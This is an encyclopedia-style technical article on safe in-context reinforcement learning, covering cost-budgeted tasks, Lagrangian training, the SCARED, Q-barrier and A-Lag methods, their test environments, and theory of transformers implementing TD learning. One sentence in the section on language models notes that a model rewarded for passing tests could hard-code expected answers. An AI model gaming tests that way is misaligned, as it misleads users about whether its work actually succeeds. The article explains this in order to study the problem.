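# Safe in-context reinforcement learning

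## Constrained tasks, cost budgets and the test environments

In safe in-context reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves at an unfamiliar task over repeated attempts while trying to keep the harm it causes within a limit that a user sets. The agent is a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during these attempts. Only its input changes. The network computes each new action from a growing record of its earlier actions on the task and the resulting rewards and costs.

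*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) formally states the problem and proposes SCARED, a method that trains such an agent by trial and error on many tasks with cost limits. Four of the same researchers then wrote two follow-up papers about corrections applied while the trained agent is running. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called the Q-barrier, which makes an action less likely when its predicted future cost exceeds what is left of the limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called A-Lag, which penalizes each action's predicted cost by an adjustable weight. All three papers use the same five test environments, but the versions differ more than the shared names suggest.

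### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment then produces a numerical reward and the next state. A policy maps each state to an action or, more often, to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state to termination or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

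SafeDarkRoom is the simplest of the five environments. The agent starts at the center of a 9 by 9 grid, and its state consists only of its position. One cell hides a goal, and 25 cells hide obstacles. Reaching the goal yields a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps yield a reward of 0, so the return is either 1 or 0. Each visit to an obstacle cell adds a cost of 1 but does not stop the agent. The episode ends after 30 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

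A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state onward if it follows its policy. Suppose the agent already knows where the goal is and stands three clear cells away from it. The next reward is 0, but the value of the state is close to 1. People new to the field tend to mix up the two quantities, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confusing reward with value" first among practical pitfalls. A critic is a learned estimate of a value function, usually a second network trained alongside the policy. A cost critic estimates the total future cost that follows an action.

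Most networks in this field are transformers. A transformer turns each item in a sequence into a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list with a weighted mixture of the lists at earlier positions. The weights depend on what those positions contain. Given a sequence of past states, actions, rewards and costs that ends in the current state, the transformer outputs probabilities for the next action.

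### Costs and budgets

A user normally knows how much damage they can tolerate, so it would be better to state that limit directly than to use the cruder method of subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. A penalty of, say, 0.1 for every obstacle hit does make the agent avoid obstacles, but the user can't tell how many it will still hit, because that depends on the map, the distance to the goal and the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

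The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard formal model that allows this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a start distribution, a time limit $T$, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$ and a cost budget $\delta$. Each action yields a reward and a cost. Write $\tau$ for an episode, $G(\tau)$ for its return and $G_c(\tau)$ for its total cost. The task is then to find a policy $\pi$ that solves

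$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau)] \le \delta .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expected value, an average over the randomness in the policy and the environment, so the constraint limits only the average cost per episode. With a budget of 5, a policy exactly meets the constraint if half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 10, double the budget. Assessing individual episodes therefore requires measuring how often they exceed the budget and by how much, as some of the later experiments do.

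A CMDP also requires a cost that can be measured. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a cost signal and a sensible budget, that choosing the budget may take domain knowledge, and that unmodeled hazards remain a risk. For example, if a robot scratches the floor and no sensor detects scratches, the damage adds nothing to the measured cost.

As an episode goes on, the agent uses up its allowance. The remaining budget after $t$ steps is

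$$B_t = \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i ,$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of step $i$. An agent in SafeDarkRoom that starts with a budget of 5 and enters two obstacle cells has 3 left. At the next episode the count goes back to 5. Thrift earns nothing here: an agent that spends 1 in the first episode does not get 9 in the second.

The papers usually call this quantity "cost-to-go" (CTG), which can mislead. Moeini and colleagues define cost-to-go as the total cost still to come in the episode, but their algorithm gives the network the remaining budget, which starts at the full budget and falls by each cost the agent incurs. In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues explain this distinction for their own version of the input. An agent with 3 left in its budget may go on to incur a cost of 0 or 12, and the input doesn't indicate which.

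### Putting a price on cost

The ordinary way to train a policy under a cost limit is to go back to the penalty after all, but to let its size move. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on power systems, gives the formula in compact form. For a single constraint, and with $\delta$ for the limit, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - \delta\bigr), \qquad \max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) .$$

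Here $J_r$ is the expected return of the policy, $J_c$ is its expected total cost, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. The minimum over $\lambda$ enforces the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ lowers the whole expression without bound, so that policy cannot be the maximum. If the policy stays under the limit, the bracket is negative and the minimizing $\lambda$ is 0, so its cost is not penalized.

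For any fixed $\lambda$, $\lambda\delta$ does not depend on the policy, so improving the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), this is why people also call the scheme reward shaping.

PPO-Lagrangian combines the moving price with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and clips its objective, so that a single update gains nothing by moving action probabilities far from where they were. Training alternates between two updates. PPO improves the policy on the priced reward, and then the price follows the latest costs:

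$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average episode cost} - \delta)\bigr),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Take SafeDarkRoom with a budget of 5 and a step size of 0.02. The untrained policy blunders about at an average cost of 9, so the price goes from 0 to 0.08. An obstacle now weighs 0.08 against the 1 that the goal is worth, which is too little to matter much. Two more batches at a cost of 9 bring the price to 0.24. At this point a route to the goal through five obstacles is a net loss, and the policy starts to profit from detours. If the average cost then drops to 3, the price comes down to 0.20 and the policy can afford a little more risk.

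*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among model-free approaches (those that do not learn a model of the environment), and credits PPO-Lagrangian with relatively stable policy updates, though it needs more training data. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for violations, rises only after violations have happened. By the time it is high enough, the policy may overreact, the multiplier falls, and the cycle repeats. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained these oscillations in terms of control engineering. The classical update amounts to integral control, which responds to the accumulated past error. They added terms for the present error and its rate of change, and reported fewer problems with overshoot and what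 was then the best result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) applies another control engineering technique and reports a shorter delay and better constraint satisfaction than its baselines, at a competitive reward.

Oscillation during training is tolerable if training happens in a simulator and the finished policy is used on the task it trained for. The more serious problem for safe in-context reinforcement learning is that PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier only during training. The finished policy's caution suits one distribution of tasks and one cost limit, and if the policy is moved to a map with obstacles in different places, there is no longer a multiplier to correct its behavior. Kwon and colleagues, in the Q-barrier paper, cite work on diabetes control in which policies trained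 under safety constraints violated them on simulated patients they had not encountered before.

Including the remaining budget in the policy's input partly addresses the fixed limit. *PowerZooJax* includes Sauté PPO, which adds the remaining budget to each observation and then runs plain PPO. The cost-to-go input in safe in-context reinforcement learning uses the same idea, in the hope that a policy trained with many different budgets can act differently when the remaining budget is small. This helps with a new budget but does not, by itself, help with a new map.

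### The objective over a whole deployment

An in-context agent gets several attempts at one new task and keeps its record across them. Call such a run of $K$ episodes a deployment, and write $\tau_k$ for its $k$-th episode. Moeini and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,K ,$$

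where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training chooses $\theta$. The test task is a CMDP that training did not include, and both the task and $\theta$ stay the same through all $K$ episodes, so the agent can improve only through what its record contains.

The objective sums return over all $K$ episodes, so it rewards fast learning. In SafeDarkRoom, where $K$ is 50, an agent that first finds the goal in episode 5 and reaches it every time afterwards collects a total return of 46. An agent that first finds it in episode 30 collects 21, although both perform equally well by the last episode.

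The constraint is strict because it applies separately to each of the $K$ episodes, with the same limit every time. The agent must meet that limit even in the first episode, when it does not yet know where anything is.

In conventional reinforcement learning, the agent makes its mistakes in training, and users see only the finished policy. An in-context agent explores after release, on the user's own task, so users see its mistakes too. For example, a warehouse robot might learn where a glass shelf is by driving into it, then behave flawlessly from the tenth attempt onward. A test that covered only the last few episodes would give this robot a perfect score even though it had broken the shelf.

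This conflict arises in SafeDarkRoom because the agent cannot see obstacles and can locate one only by entering it, which uses up some of its cost budget. Obstacles fill 25 of 81 cells, or 31%. If they were spread evenly over the grid, an agent would hit one for roughly every three new cells it tried. With a budget of 1, it could therefore try about three unknown cells per episode, and after that it would have to keep to cells it already knew or stand still. An agent that never leaves the center meets every budget but earns a return of 0 in all 50 episodes, so a low cost means little without the return.

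The Q-barrier paper has a different constraint. There, Kwon and colleagues limit only the average over the deployment:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta .$$

An agent that meets the limit in every episode also meets it on average, but an agent can meet it on average and still exceed it in some episodes. For example, with $K = 50$ episodes and a budget of 5, the average constraint allows a total cost of 250 over the deployment. An agent with an expected cost of 15 in each of the first ten episodes and 2 in each of the remaining forty has an expected total of 150 + 80 = 230, or 4.6 per episode. It satisfies the average constraint but reaches three times the per-episode limit in each of the first ten episodes, when it has the least information about its environment.

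The two constraints favor different ways of searching. With a budget of 1, the average constraint allows an agent to explore the grid recklessly in its first episode, hit 20 obstacles and avoid them all from then on. Its average cost is 0.4, less than half the budget, and its total return is likely to be excellent because it learned the map early. The per-episode constraint rules this out, since the cost of the first episode is twenty times the budget. An agent that respects it has to search a few cells at a time over many episodes and accept a lower total return. The average constraint lets an agent trade early damage for later return, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost stands for. An average limit fits motor wear or fuel consumption reasonably well, because these add up over time, but it doesn't fit collisions with people, because later safe episodes don't make up for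 them.

Each of these two papers plots safety in a way that matches its own constraint. Moeini and colleagues plot the highest episode cost of a deployment against the budget, while the Q-barrier paper plots the average episode cost, so the two plots are not directly comparable. The Q-barrier rule is stricter than the paper's objective, because it compares predicted cost with a remaining budget that resets to $\delta$ at the start of every episode. In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues returned to the constraint on every episode.

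### The five environments

SafeDarkRoom is based on DarkRoom, a common test for in-context agents that has a hidden goal and no obstacles. An agent that knew the map would need only its position on the grid to act perfectly, but the agent isn't told which map it is on and can learn this only from the rewards and costs in its record. Suppose that in episode 1 the agent enters the cell two steps to the right of the center and incurs a cost of 1. When it stands at the center again in episode 2 with a full budget, its current state contains no information about the obstacle, so it has to use its record to know that the obstacle is there.

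Two further environments move the same puzzle into continuous space, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A simulated robot, either a simple one called Point or a wheeled one called Car, has to drive to a goal and avoid hazards. Such robots normally detect both with lidar, a range sensor, but here the researchers removed it or, in the A-Lag paper's wording, broke it. The robot senses its own motion (such as velocity, acceleration and rotation) and finds a hazard by touching it. Reaching the goal yields a single reward. In the A-Lag version, the return is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the success rate. The robot has 75 decisions per episode to reach the goal. The papers' names for these tasks include SafeDarkMujoco, SafetyPoint and SafetyCar, and PointGoal and CarGoal.

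HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot and Ant a four-legged one. In both, a speed limit is hidden from the agent instead of a place. Each task has its own limit, equal to a default value times some factor. Running faster increases the return, which reaches the hundreds here, but running above the limit incurs cost. The best policy runs as fast as the limit and the budget allow, and the agent can find the limit only by exceeding it. The budget range for these two environments starts at 0. With a budget of exactly 0, the agent may not exceed the limit in any episode, so it cannot find the limit. The best it can do is stay at or below the lowest limit that occurred in training.

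In SafeDarkRoom and the two navigation tasks, goals and hazards are mostly near the center in training maps and mostly near the edge in test maps. The running robots are tested with unseen speed limits from the same range as in training. The table lists the settings that affect safety, by method where the three sets of experiments differ.

| Environment | Hidden from the agent | What brings cost | Episodes per test task | Budget per episode |
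|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Position of goal and obstacles | Entering an obstacle cell, 1 each time | 50 | SCARED 1–10; Q-barrier and A-Lag 1–15 |
| Point and Car navigation | Position of goal and hazards, until contact | Touching a hazard | SCARED and A-Lag 20; Q-barrier 15 | 10–50 |
| HalfCheetah and Ant | The velocity limit | Running faster than the limit | SCARED 20; Q-barrier and A-Lag 10 | SCARED and Q-barrier 0–5; A-Lag 0–15 |

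Some of the differences are larger than the table shows. For the A-Lag experiments, Kwon and colleagues enlarged the grid to 13 by 13 cells and doubled the obstacles to 50. The obstacle density hardly changes (30% of cells instead of 31%), but there are twice as many cells to search and the edge is six cells from the center instead of four, while the time limit is still 30 steps. Finding a distant goal is therefore harder in the large grid than in the small one. In the episodes recorded for training on the large grid, the demonstrating agent also stays on the goal after reaching it until the time is up.

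The speed limits changed as well. In the SCARED experiments, the factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, so the highest limit is at most twice the lowest. Both follow-up papers use factors from 0.5 to 2.0, a fourfold range, and an agent that assumes the lowest limit to stay safe gives up far more return there. Episodes also grew from 75 steps to 200, which reduces the cost per step that a given budget allows. A budget of 5, the highest in the Q-barrier experiments, allows an average cost of 0.025 per step over 200 steps, compared with 0.067 over the 75 steps used in the SCARED experiments. A-Lag's highest budget, 15 over 200 steps, allows 0.075 per step, which is close to the SCARED figure.

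Some budgets in SafeDarkRoom barely constrain the agent. An agent wandering at random for 30 steps on a 9 by 9 grid with evenly spread obstacles would enter about 9 of them. On the test maps it would probably enter fewer, because it starts at the center and the obstacles crowd the edge. In the SCARED experiments with budgets from 1 to 10, nearly every budget is below 9. With budgets from 1 to 15, about four in ten are above it, and an aimless agent would on average comply with those. A result averaged over the whole range therefore mixes budgets that require care with budgets that require almost none. The place to look for evidence of safe learning is the low end, where the agent is allowed only one or two mistakes per episode.

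## How a network with fixed weights learns a new task from its history

To avoid an obstacle that the agent hit twenty episodes earlier in SafeDarkRoom, the network has to use the entry in its history from that collision (a cost of 1 at a certain cell) to choose a different action.

### From record to action

In the A-Lag paper, Kwon and colleagues give the transformer four tokens (items of its input sequence) for every completed step: one for the state, one for the action, one for the reward and one for the cost. These come in different forms, so a separate trained encoder turns each kind into a list of numbers of the same length. Rewards and costs first pass through a signed logarithm,

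$$\psi(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\log(1+|z|),$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 100 into 4.62, so that the scales of different environments don't lie too far apart.

The state token carries two more inputs. One is the remaining budget (CTG), and the other is the return-to-go target (RTG), which states how much reward the policy should still collect in the episode. The network encodes both and adds them to the encoded state:

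$$e_{\text{state}} = E_s(S) + E_{\text{RTG}}(\psi(\text{RTG})) + E_{\text{CTG}}(\psi(\text{CTG})).$$

Suppose the agent stands at the center of the grid with a remaining budget of 3. The sequence then ends with a state token that combines the agent's position, this budget and a target of 1. Each layer of the transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into this last one, and an output layer converts the result into a probability for each direction. The agent samples a direction from these probabilities, say "right", and hits an obstacle. The action, a reward of 0 and a cost of 1 become the next three tokens. A new state token follows with a remaining budget of 2, and the computation repeats. The simulated robots have continuous actions, so for them the output layer gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each part of the action.

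During training, the sequence includes the recorded action that the network must predict. A mask stops each token from drawing on later tokens, so the network can't copy that action.

Each forward pass produces one action, so learning is visible only when one compares many passes with a growing record between them. The network outputs the same probabilities whenever it receives the same sequence. If the agent tends to go right from the center in episode 1 and up in episode 20, something in the sequence must have caused the change. The cause could be the longer record, but it could also be a smaller remaining budget or a different return target. To isolate learning, a researcher would keep the state, budget and target fixed and change only the earlier history.

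### Training by imitation

An untrained transformer makes no sensible use of its record. One way to train it is to have it imitate another algorithm while that algorithm learns. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning, with weight updates, separately on many tasks. They saved everything the agents did, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones, and trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from what came before it. With $N$ recorded histories, the loss is

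$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\bigl(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\bigr),$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $o_t$ the current observation and $h_{t-1}$ the history up to that point. The loss is low if the network gives the recorded actions a high probability.

Training a network to copy actions produces a learner here because the copied agent keeps improving. The next action in a history tends to come from a slightly better policy than the earlier ones, so to predict it well the network has to infer both how good the policy is and how it is improving. This works only if the context spans several episodes, since a few steps show no visible progress. But a transformer's computation grows with the square of the context length, and a full SafeDarkRoom deployment of 50 episodes with 30 steps each would take up to 6,000 tokens. Laskin and colleagues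 therefore trained on stretches of history that cover several episodes but not the whole run.

In one test, Laskin and colleagues used a bandit, a task with a single state in which each action (an "arm") gives a random reward. It had ten arms and lasted 100 trials. The better rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm Distillation did better after this switch than RL², an earlier method that trains by trial and error, although both learned well on bandits like those in training. A transformer that imitated only fully trained experts did poorly in both cases, which fits the idea that it matters whether the data shows an agent improving. They also reported that the distilled learner needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

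Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learning histories and trained on answers. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a set of recorded interactions with a task and one state from it, and has to name the best action in that state:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta\bigl(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\bigr).$$

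Here $a^\star$ is the best action and $D_j$ contains the first $j$ recorded interactions, so the network is trained on short histories as well as long ones.

The trained network explores even though this loss has no term for exploration. When the record holds only a few pulls of a bandit's arms, the best arm is still uncertain, so the network spreads its probability, perhaps 60% on one arm, 30% on another and 10% on a third. An agent that samples its action from these probabilities tries one of the less likely arms 40% of the time. As the record grows, the probabilities concentrate on one arm and the agent explores less. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits and found that it explored about as well as algorithms designed by hand for the purpose. When it had to choose an arm using a fixed set of noisy data, it clearly beat the rule of picking the arm with the highest average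 reward in that data.

The drawback is that someone must know the best action for every training task. This is trivial in a bandit, but in other settings it may take a separate, possibly long, run of reinforcement learning on each task. Algorithm Distillation doesn't need these labels, but its training histories must show visible improvement.

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the resulting agent's quality depend less on the quality of the data. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026) describe several such methods in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025), for example, estimates how good each action is, given the context, and derives a better policy from those estimates, so the agent can improve on mediocre recorded behavior. Another method retrieves relevant past transitions and infers local action values from them.

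### Training by trial and error

The alternative is to let the network act on many training tasks and reinforce whatever earns reward, with the history as part of its input. The data then contain no algorithm to copy. *AMAGO* (2023), by Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, is the example that matters most here. According to Moeini and colleagues, its loss is a variant of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a critic and a policy side by side. In the basic form of DDPG, with the history $H_t$ added to every input, the two losses are

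$$\bigl(Q(S_t,H_t,A_t) - [R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},H_{t+1},\pi(S_{t+1},H_{t+1}))]\bigr)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -Q(S_t,H_t,\pi(S_t,H_t)).$$

$Q$ is the critic's estimate of the reward that will follow an action, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first loss trains the critic to bring each estimate closer to the reward just received plus the critic's estimate one step later. The second trains the policy to favor actions with high estimates.

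The history makes exploration worthwhile. Stepping into an unexplored corner of a dark room brings no reward by itself, but it adds information to the history that helps the agent earn more reward later. If the critic counts rewards across episodes, it can learn to rate such a step highly when the corner is unexplored and poorly otherwise.

Moeini and colleagues later built SCARED on AMAGO's actor-critic design. Others have trained in-context agents with variants of PPO or with a third algorithm, Muesli. All of these losses work, which suggests that the choice of loss matters less than having many tasks and a long history in the input. The drawback compared with imitation is that the network must interact with all those tasks during training, which requires simulators for them.

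### A learning algorithm inside the forward pass

A common hypothesis is that a network trained in either way improves on a new task because its forward pass runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the record as data. This is not very surprising for a network trained by imitation, because it had such an algorithm to copy. If the network was trained by trial and error, the algorithm would have to emerge during training without an example to copy.

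The best-studied candidate is temporal-difference learning, or TD, a standard way to estimate a value function. After each step, TD compares the old estimate for a state with the reward plus the estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way:

$$v(S) \leftarrow v(S) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma\, v(S') - v(S)\,].$$

The term in brackets is the TD error. Suppose cell A is next to the goal cell B, all values start at 0, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent moves from A to B and receives a reward of 1. The TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of A rises from 0 to 0.5. If the algorithm processes the same recorded step again, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75.

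Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that attention can compute exactly this. They wrote the record as a matrix with one column per recorded step and a last column for the state in question. With A encoded as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and $\gamma = 0.9$, the matrix for the example is

$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

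In the left column, the first two numbers encode A, the next two encode B times 0.9, and the last is the reward. The right column is a query for the value of A, and the answer will build up in its bottom entry, which starts at 0.

An attention layer computes a match score between two columns, which determines how much it copies from one to the other. With the weights that Wang and colleagues constructed, the score between a recorded step and the question is −0.5 times the overlap of their states. Both columns start with A, so the overlap is 1 and the score is −0.5. The layer multiplies this score by the reward of 1 at the bottom of the recorded step's column and adds the product to the bottom of the right-hand column, which becomes −0.5. The construction stores values with a minus sign and flips the sign at the end, so the output is 0.5, as in the TD update. If the question were about B,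 the overlap and the output would both be 0, which is correct because the record contains no step that starts from B.

The left column's score with itself is also −0.5, so the layer lowers that column's bottom entry from 1 to 0.5, which is the TD error for the second update. A second layer with the same weights therefore adds 0.5 × (−0.5) to the answer and brings the output to 0.75. Each layer does one round of TD, so a 15-layer network does fifteen. With more recorded steps, each layer averages over all of them.

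A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network with the same weights in each layer to estimate values on 4,000 tasks randomly generated from Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. All weights were free to change and nothing rewarded any particular method, yet the trained weights ended up close to the constructed ones, apart from scale. The network could also have implemented a rival method, the residual gradient, but training produced TD.

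The network did not learn TD when every training task had the same transition probabilities or the same state encoding. Its input matrix also puts a state, its successor and the reward into one column, whereas the agents in the safety papers receive them as separate tokens and would first have to combine them.

These experiments and proofs mostly use linear attention, which applies the match scores unchanged. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that softmax layers can carry out a variant of TD that weights each recorded step's effect on a state's value by its share of attention. It proved that the error shrinks with more layers, down to a remainder that vanishes as the record grows. The proof assumes that the record covers every state and that each state's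 attention stays almost entirely on steps from that same state (more than 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$). Under this assumption, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than 5% per layer, so the bound still allows 46% of the initial error after 15 layers. Actual networks may do much better than this worst-case bound.

Xie and colleagues also proved that the TD weights minimize a natural training loss within a restricted family of weights, in the limit where first the length of the record and then the number of layers goes to infinity. This doesn't imply that training will reach that minimum, or that no other weights do equally well.

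Repeated updates can come from chain of thought as well as from depth. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single linear attention layer can perform one TD update, averaged over the whole record, with every step it generates. The steps here are lists of numbers, not words. The error falls quickly as steps are added, then levels off at a floor roughly inversely proportional to the length of the record, so more steps can't replace missing experience. The proof that these weights minimize the training loss assumes that all training records come from the same task, although the theory is meant to explain adaptation to new tasks. But in the experiments, the weights also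 emerged from training on 5,000 different tasks.

The work above concerns estimating how good a fixed policy is, but an agent must also choose actions. According to Mo and colleagues, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) extended the theory to SARSA and actor-critic, two methods that improve the policy producing the data. Mo and colleagues' own result covers Q-learning, which can learn good behavior from a record of bad behavior. In their two-layer network, the first layer compares the actions available in the next state and the second performs the update. The comparison is soft, meaning it uses a weighted average instead of a strict maximum. By their analysis, halving the softness parameter, which makes the comparison stricter, multiplies the worst-case number of training steps by 32. They trained the network with supervision,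 using the outputs of a Q-learning update as targets, and they prescribed which tokens could attend to which.

The proofs deal only with rewards. The algebra of the TD layer would also work with costs in the bottom row, and the output would then estimate future cost, as a cost critic does. These results don't cover the further computation needed to compare that estimate with a budget and act on the comparison.

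### Learning a task or recognizing it

Another possible explanation is that the network has stored how to act in each kind of training task and uses its history only to work out which kind it is facing. This would not require a general learning algorithm, and it would work very well on tasks like those in training. Lee and colleagues proved something close to this for DPT. Under certain conditions, the network behaves like posterior sampling, a method that draws a plausible task given the evidence and acts as if that task were the true one. They also found that when DPT was trained on bandits whose rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, it learned this shared structure and exploited it, even when the algorithm that generated its training data had ignored it.

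Both accounts predict fast improvement on tasks within the training range, so good results there can't show which is right. Their predictions differ outside that range. Suppose an agent trained only on grids with the goal near the center faces a grid with the goal at the edge. It searches all the central cells and finds nothing. If it can only recognize training tasks, it has now ruled out every task it knows, and its next moves may be arbitrary. An agent with a general method would go on to cells it has not visited. If both agents then found the goal by luck, the one with the general method should return there in the next episode, while the other might go back to searching the center.

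The bandit test by Laskin and colleagues is weak evidence that the network learned a general method. The better rewards lay under odd arms in 95% of training cases, so better rewards under even arms were rare but not entirely new. The error curves that Wang and colleagues show for 300 varied tasks come from a hand-built network, so they are little evidence of what training produces. Their comparison of trained weights with the TD weights is much stronger evidence that training produces an algorithm. TD did not emerge when the training tasks were uniform, which suggests that whether a network learns a general method depends on its training set, and that narrow training lets it learn a shortcut instead.

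A decisive experiment would vary the number and diversity of training tasks, then test the network with long records on tasks clearly outside the training range. The error should keep falling as the record grows if the network runs a general learning algorithm, but level off at whatever the nearest familiar task allows if the network only recognizes tasks. Researchers could also look for the TD error inside the network, change it, and check whether the action changes as it would under the algorithm. This might work on three-layer models, but larger agents may mix both strategies. The difference matters for safety because an agent that mistakes an edge-heavy map for a familiar one will treat hazardous cells as free.

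### Language models with rewards in the prompt

Language models can also learn from rewards in their input, although most of their training consists of predicting text. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters classification tasks in which the only feedback was a reward for each answer. The models improved, but the process was unstable and the researchers had to find ways to stabilize it. The models learned even when the labels were abstract and had no meaning of their own. This is relevant to the question of recognition because a model can't recall what an arbitrary label means and has to learn it from the record.

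Monea and colleagues also found that the models were fundamentally limited in reasoning implicitly about their errors. An error carries less information than a success. With 50 possible labels, a reward identifies the right one, but a missing reward rules out only one of them. Learning mostly from successes is a particular problem for safety, because much of what an agent needs to know about safety comes from mistakes.

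*Reward Is Enough* (2025) moved from classification to tasks with sequences of actions. The model makes an attempt, receives a number as its reward, and tries again with the earlier attempts and rewards in its prompt. According to Xie and colleagues' summary in their work on chain of thought, performance improved consistently over the rounds, and the method relied on written reasoning to strengthen the effect. Their theorem about repeated TD updates may be analogous, but the proof covers one linear layer with a prearranged input, which is very different from a language model.

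In all these cases the reward alone defines success, so whatever it omits has no influence on what the agent learns. A language model rewarded for the share of tests its program passes could raise that reward by hard-coding the expected answers. In SafeDarkRoom, a route through three obstacles and a detour around them both earn a return of 1. Without cost tokens, the two episodes look equally successful in the history, and an agent that learns well from it has as much reason to repeat the route with three collisions as the detour.

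Adding costs to the record gives the network information about the collisions but doesn't make it avoid them. If training rewards only the return, it doesn't teach the policy to avoid costs, and the policy might even use a cost token as a landmark on the way to the goal. If training consists of imitation, the network will respond to costs as the recorded agent did.

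## How this differs from meta-reinforcement learning and episodic methods

Suppose an obstacle lies two cells to the right of the center in SafeDarkRoom. In episode 1, the agent steps right twice, hits the obstacle, and runs out of time without finding the goal. It starts episode 2 back at the center with a full budget. An agent that learns in context still has the collision in its context. In other families of methods, the collision may instead change the network's weights, be stored in a compressed memory or a lookup table, or leave no trace.

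The largest of these families is meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little experience. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) divides it into gradient-based methods, which adapt by changing weights, and latent-belief methods, which infer a short description of the task and feed it to the policy.

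### Changing the weights

The standard gradient-based method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a few ordinary learning steps on a new task achieve a lot. With one step of size $\alpha$, and $L_i$ for the loss on task $i$, the adapted weights and the training objective are

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i') .$$

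The version with a cost penalty uses the loss

$$L_i(\theta) = -J_{r,i}(\theta) + \lambda\, J_{c,i}(\theta),$$

where $J_{r,i}$ and $J_{c,i}$ are the expected return and cost on task $i$. This is the fixed price on cost from the first section, and in this basic form the budget appears nowhere. Moeini and colleagues used MAML with a penalty as a baseline and list a weight of 1 for $\lambda$.

Suppose a policy stores separate scores for each cell and starts with a 25% probability for each direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the two steps to the right, which end in a collision, have a penalized return of −1. A basic policy-gradient step with $\alpha = 0.5$ then lowers the probability of entering the obstacle from the cell beside it to about 17%. It also makes the harmless first step less likely, because the basic estimator penalizes every action that preceded the collision. In a neural network, the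 cells share weights, so the update also changes behavior in other cells. MAML's training is supposed to find starting weights from which these side effects help.

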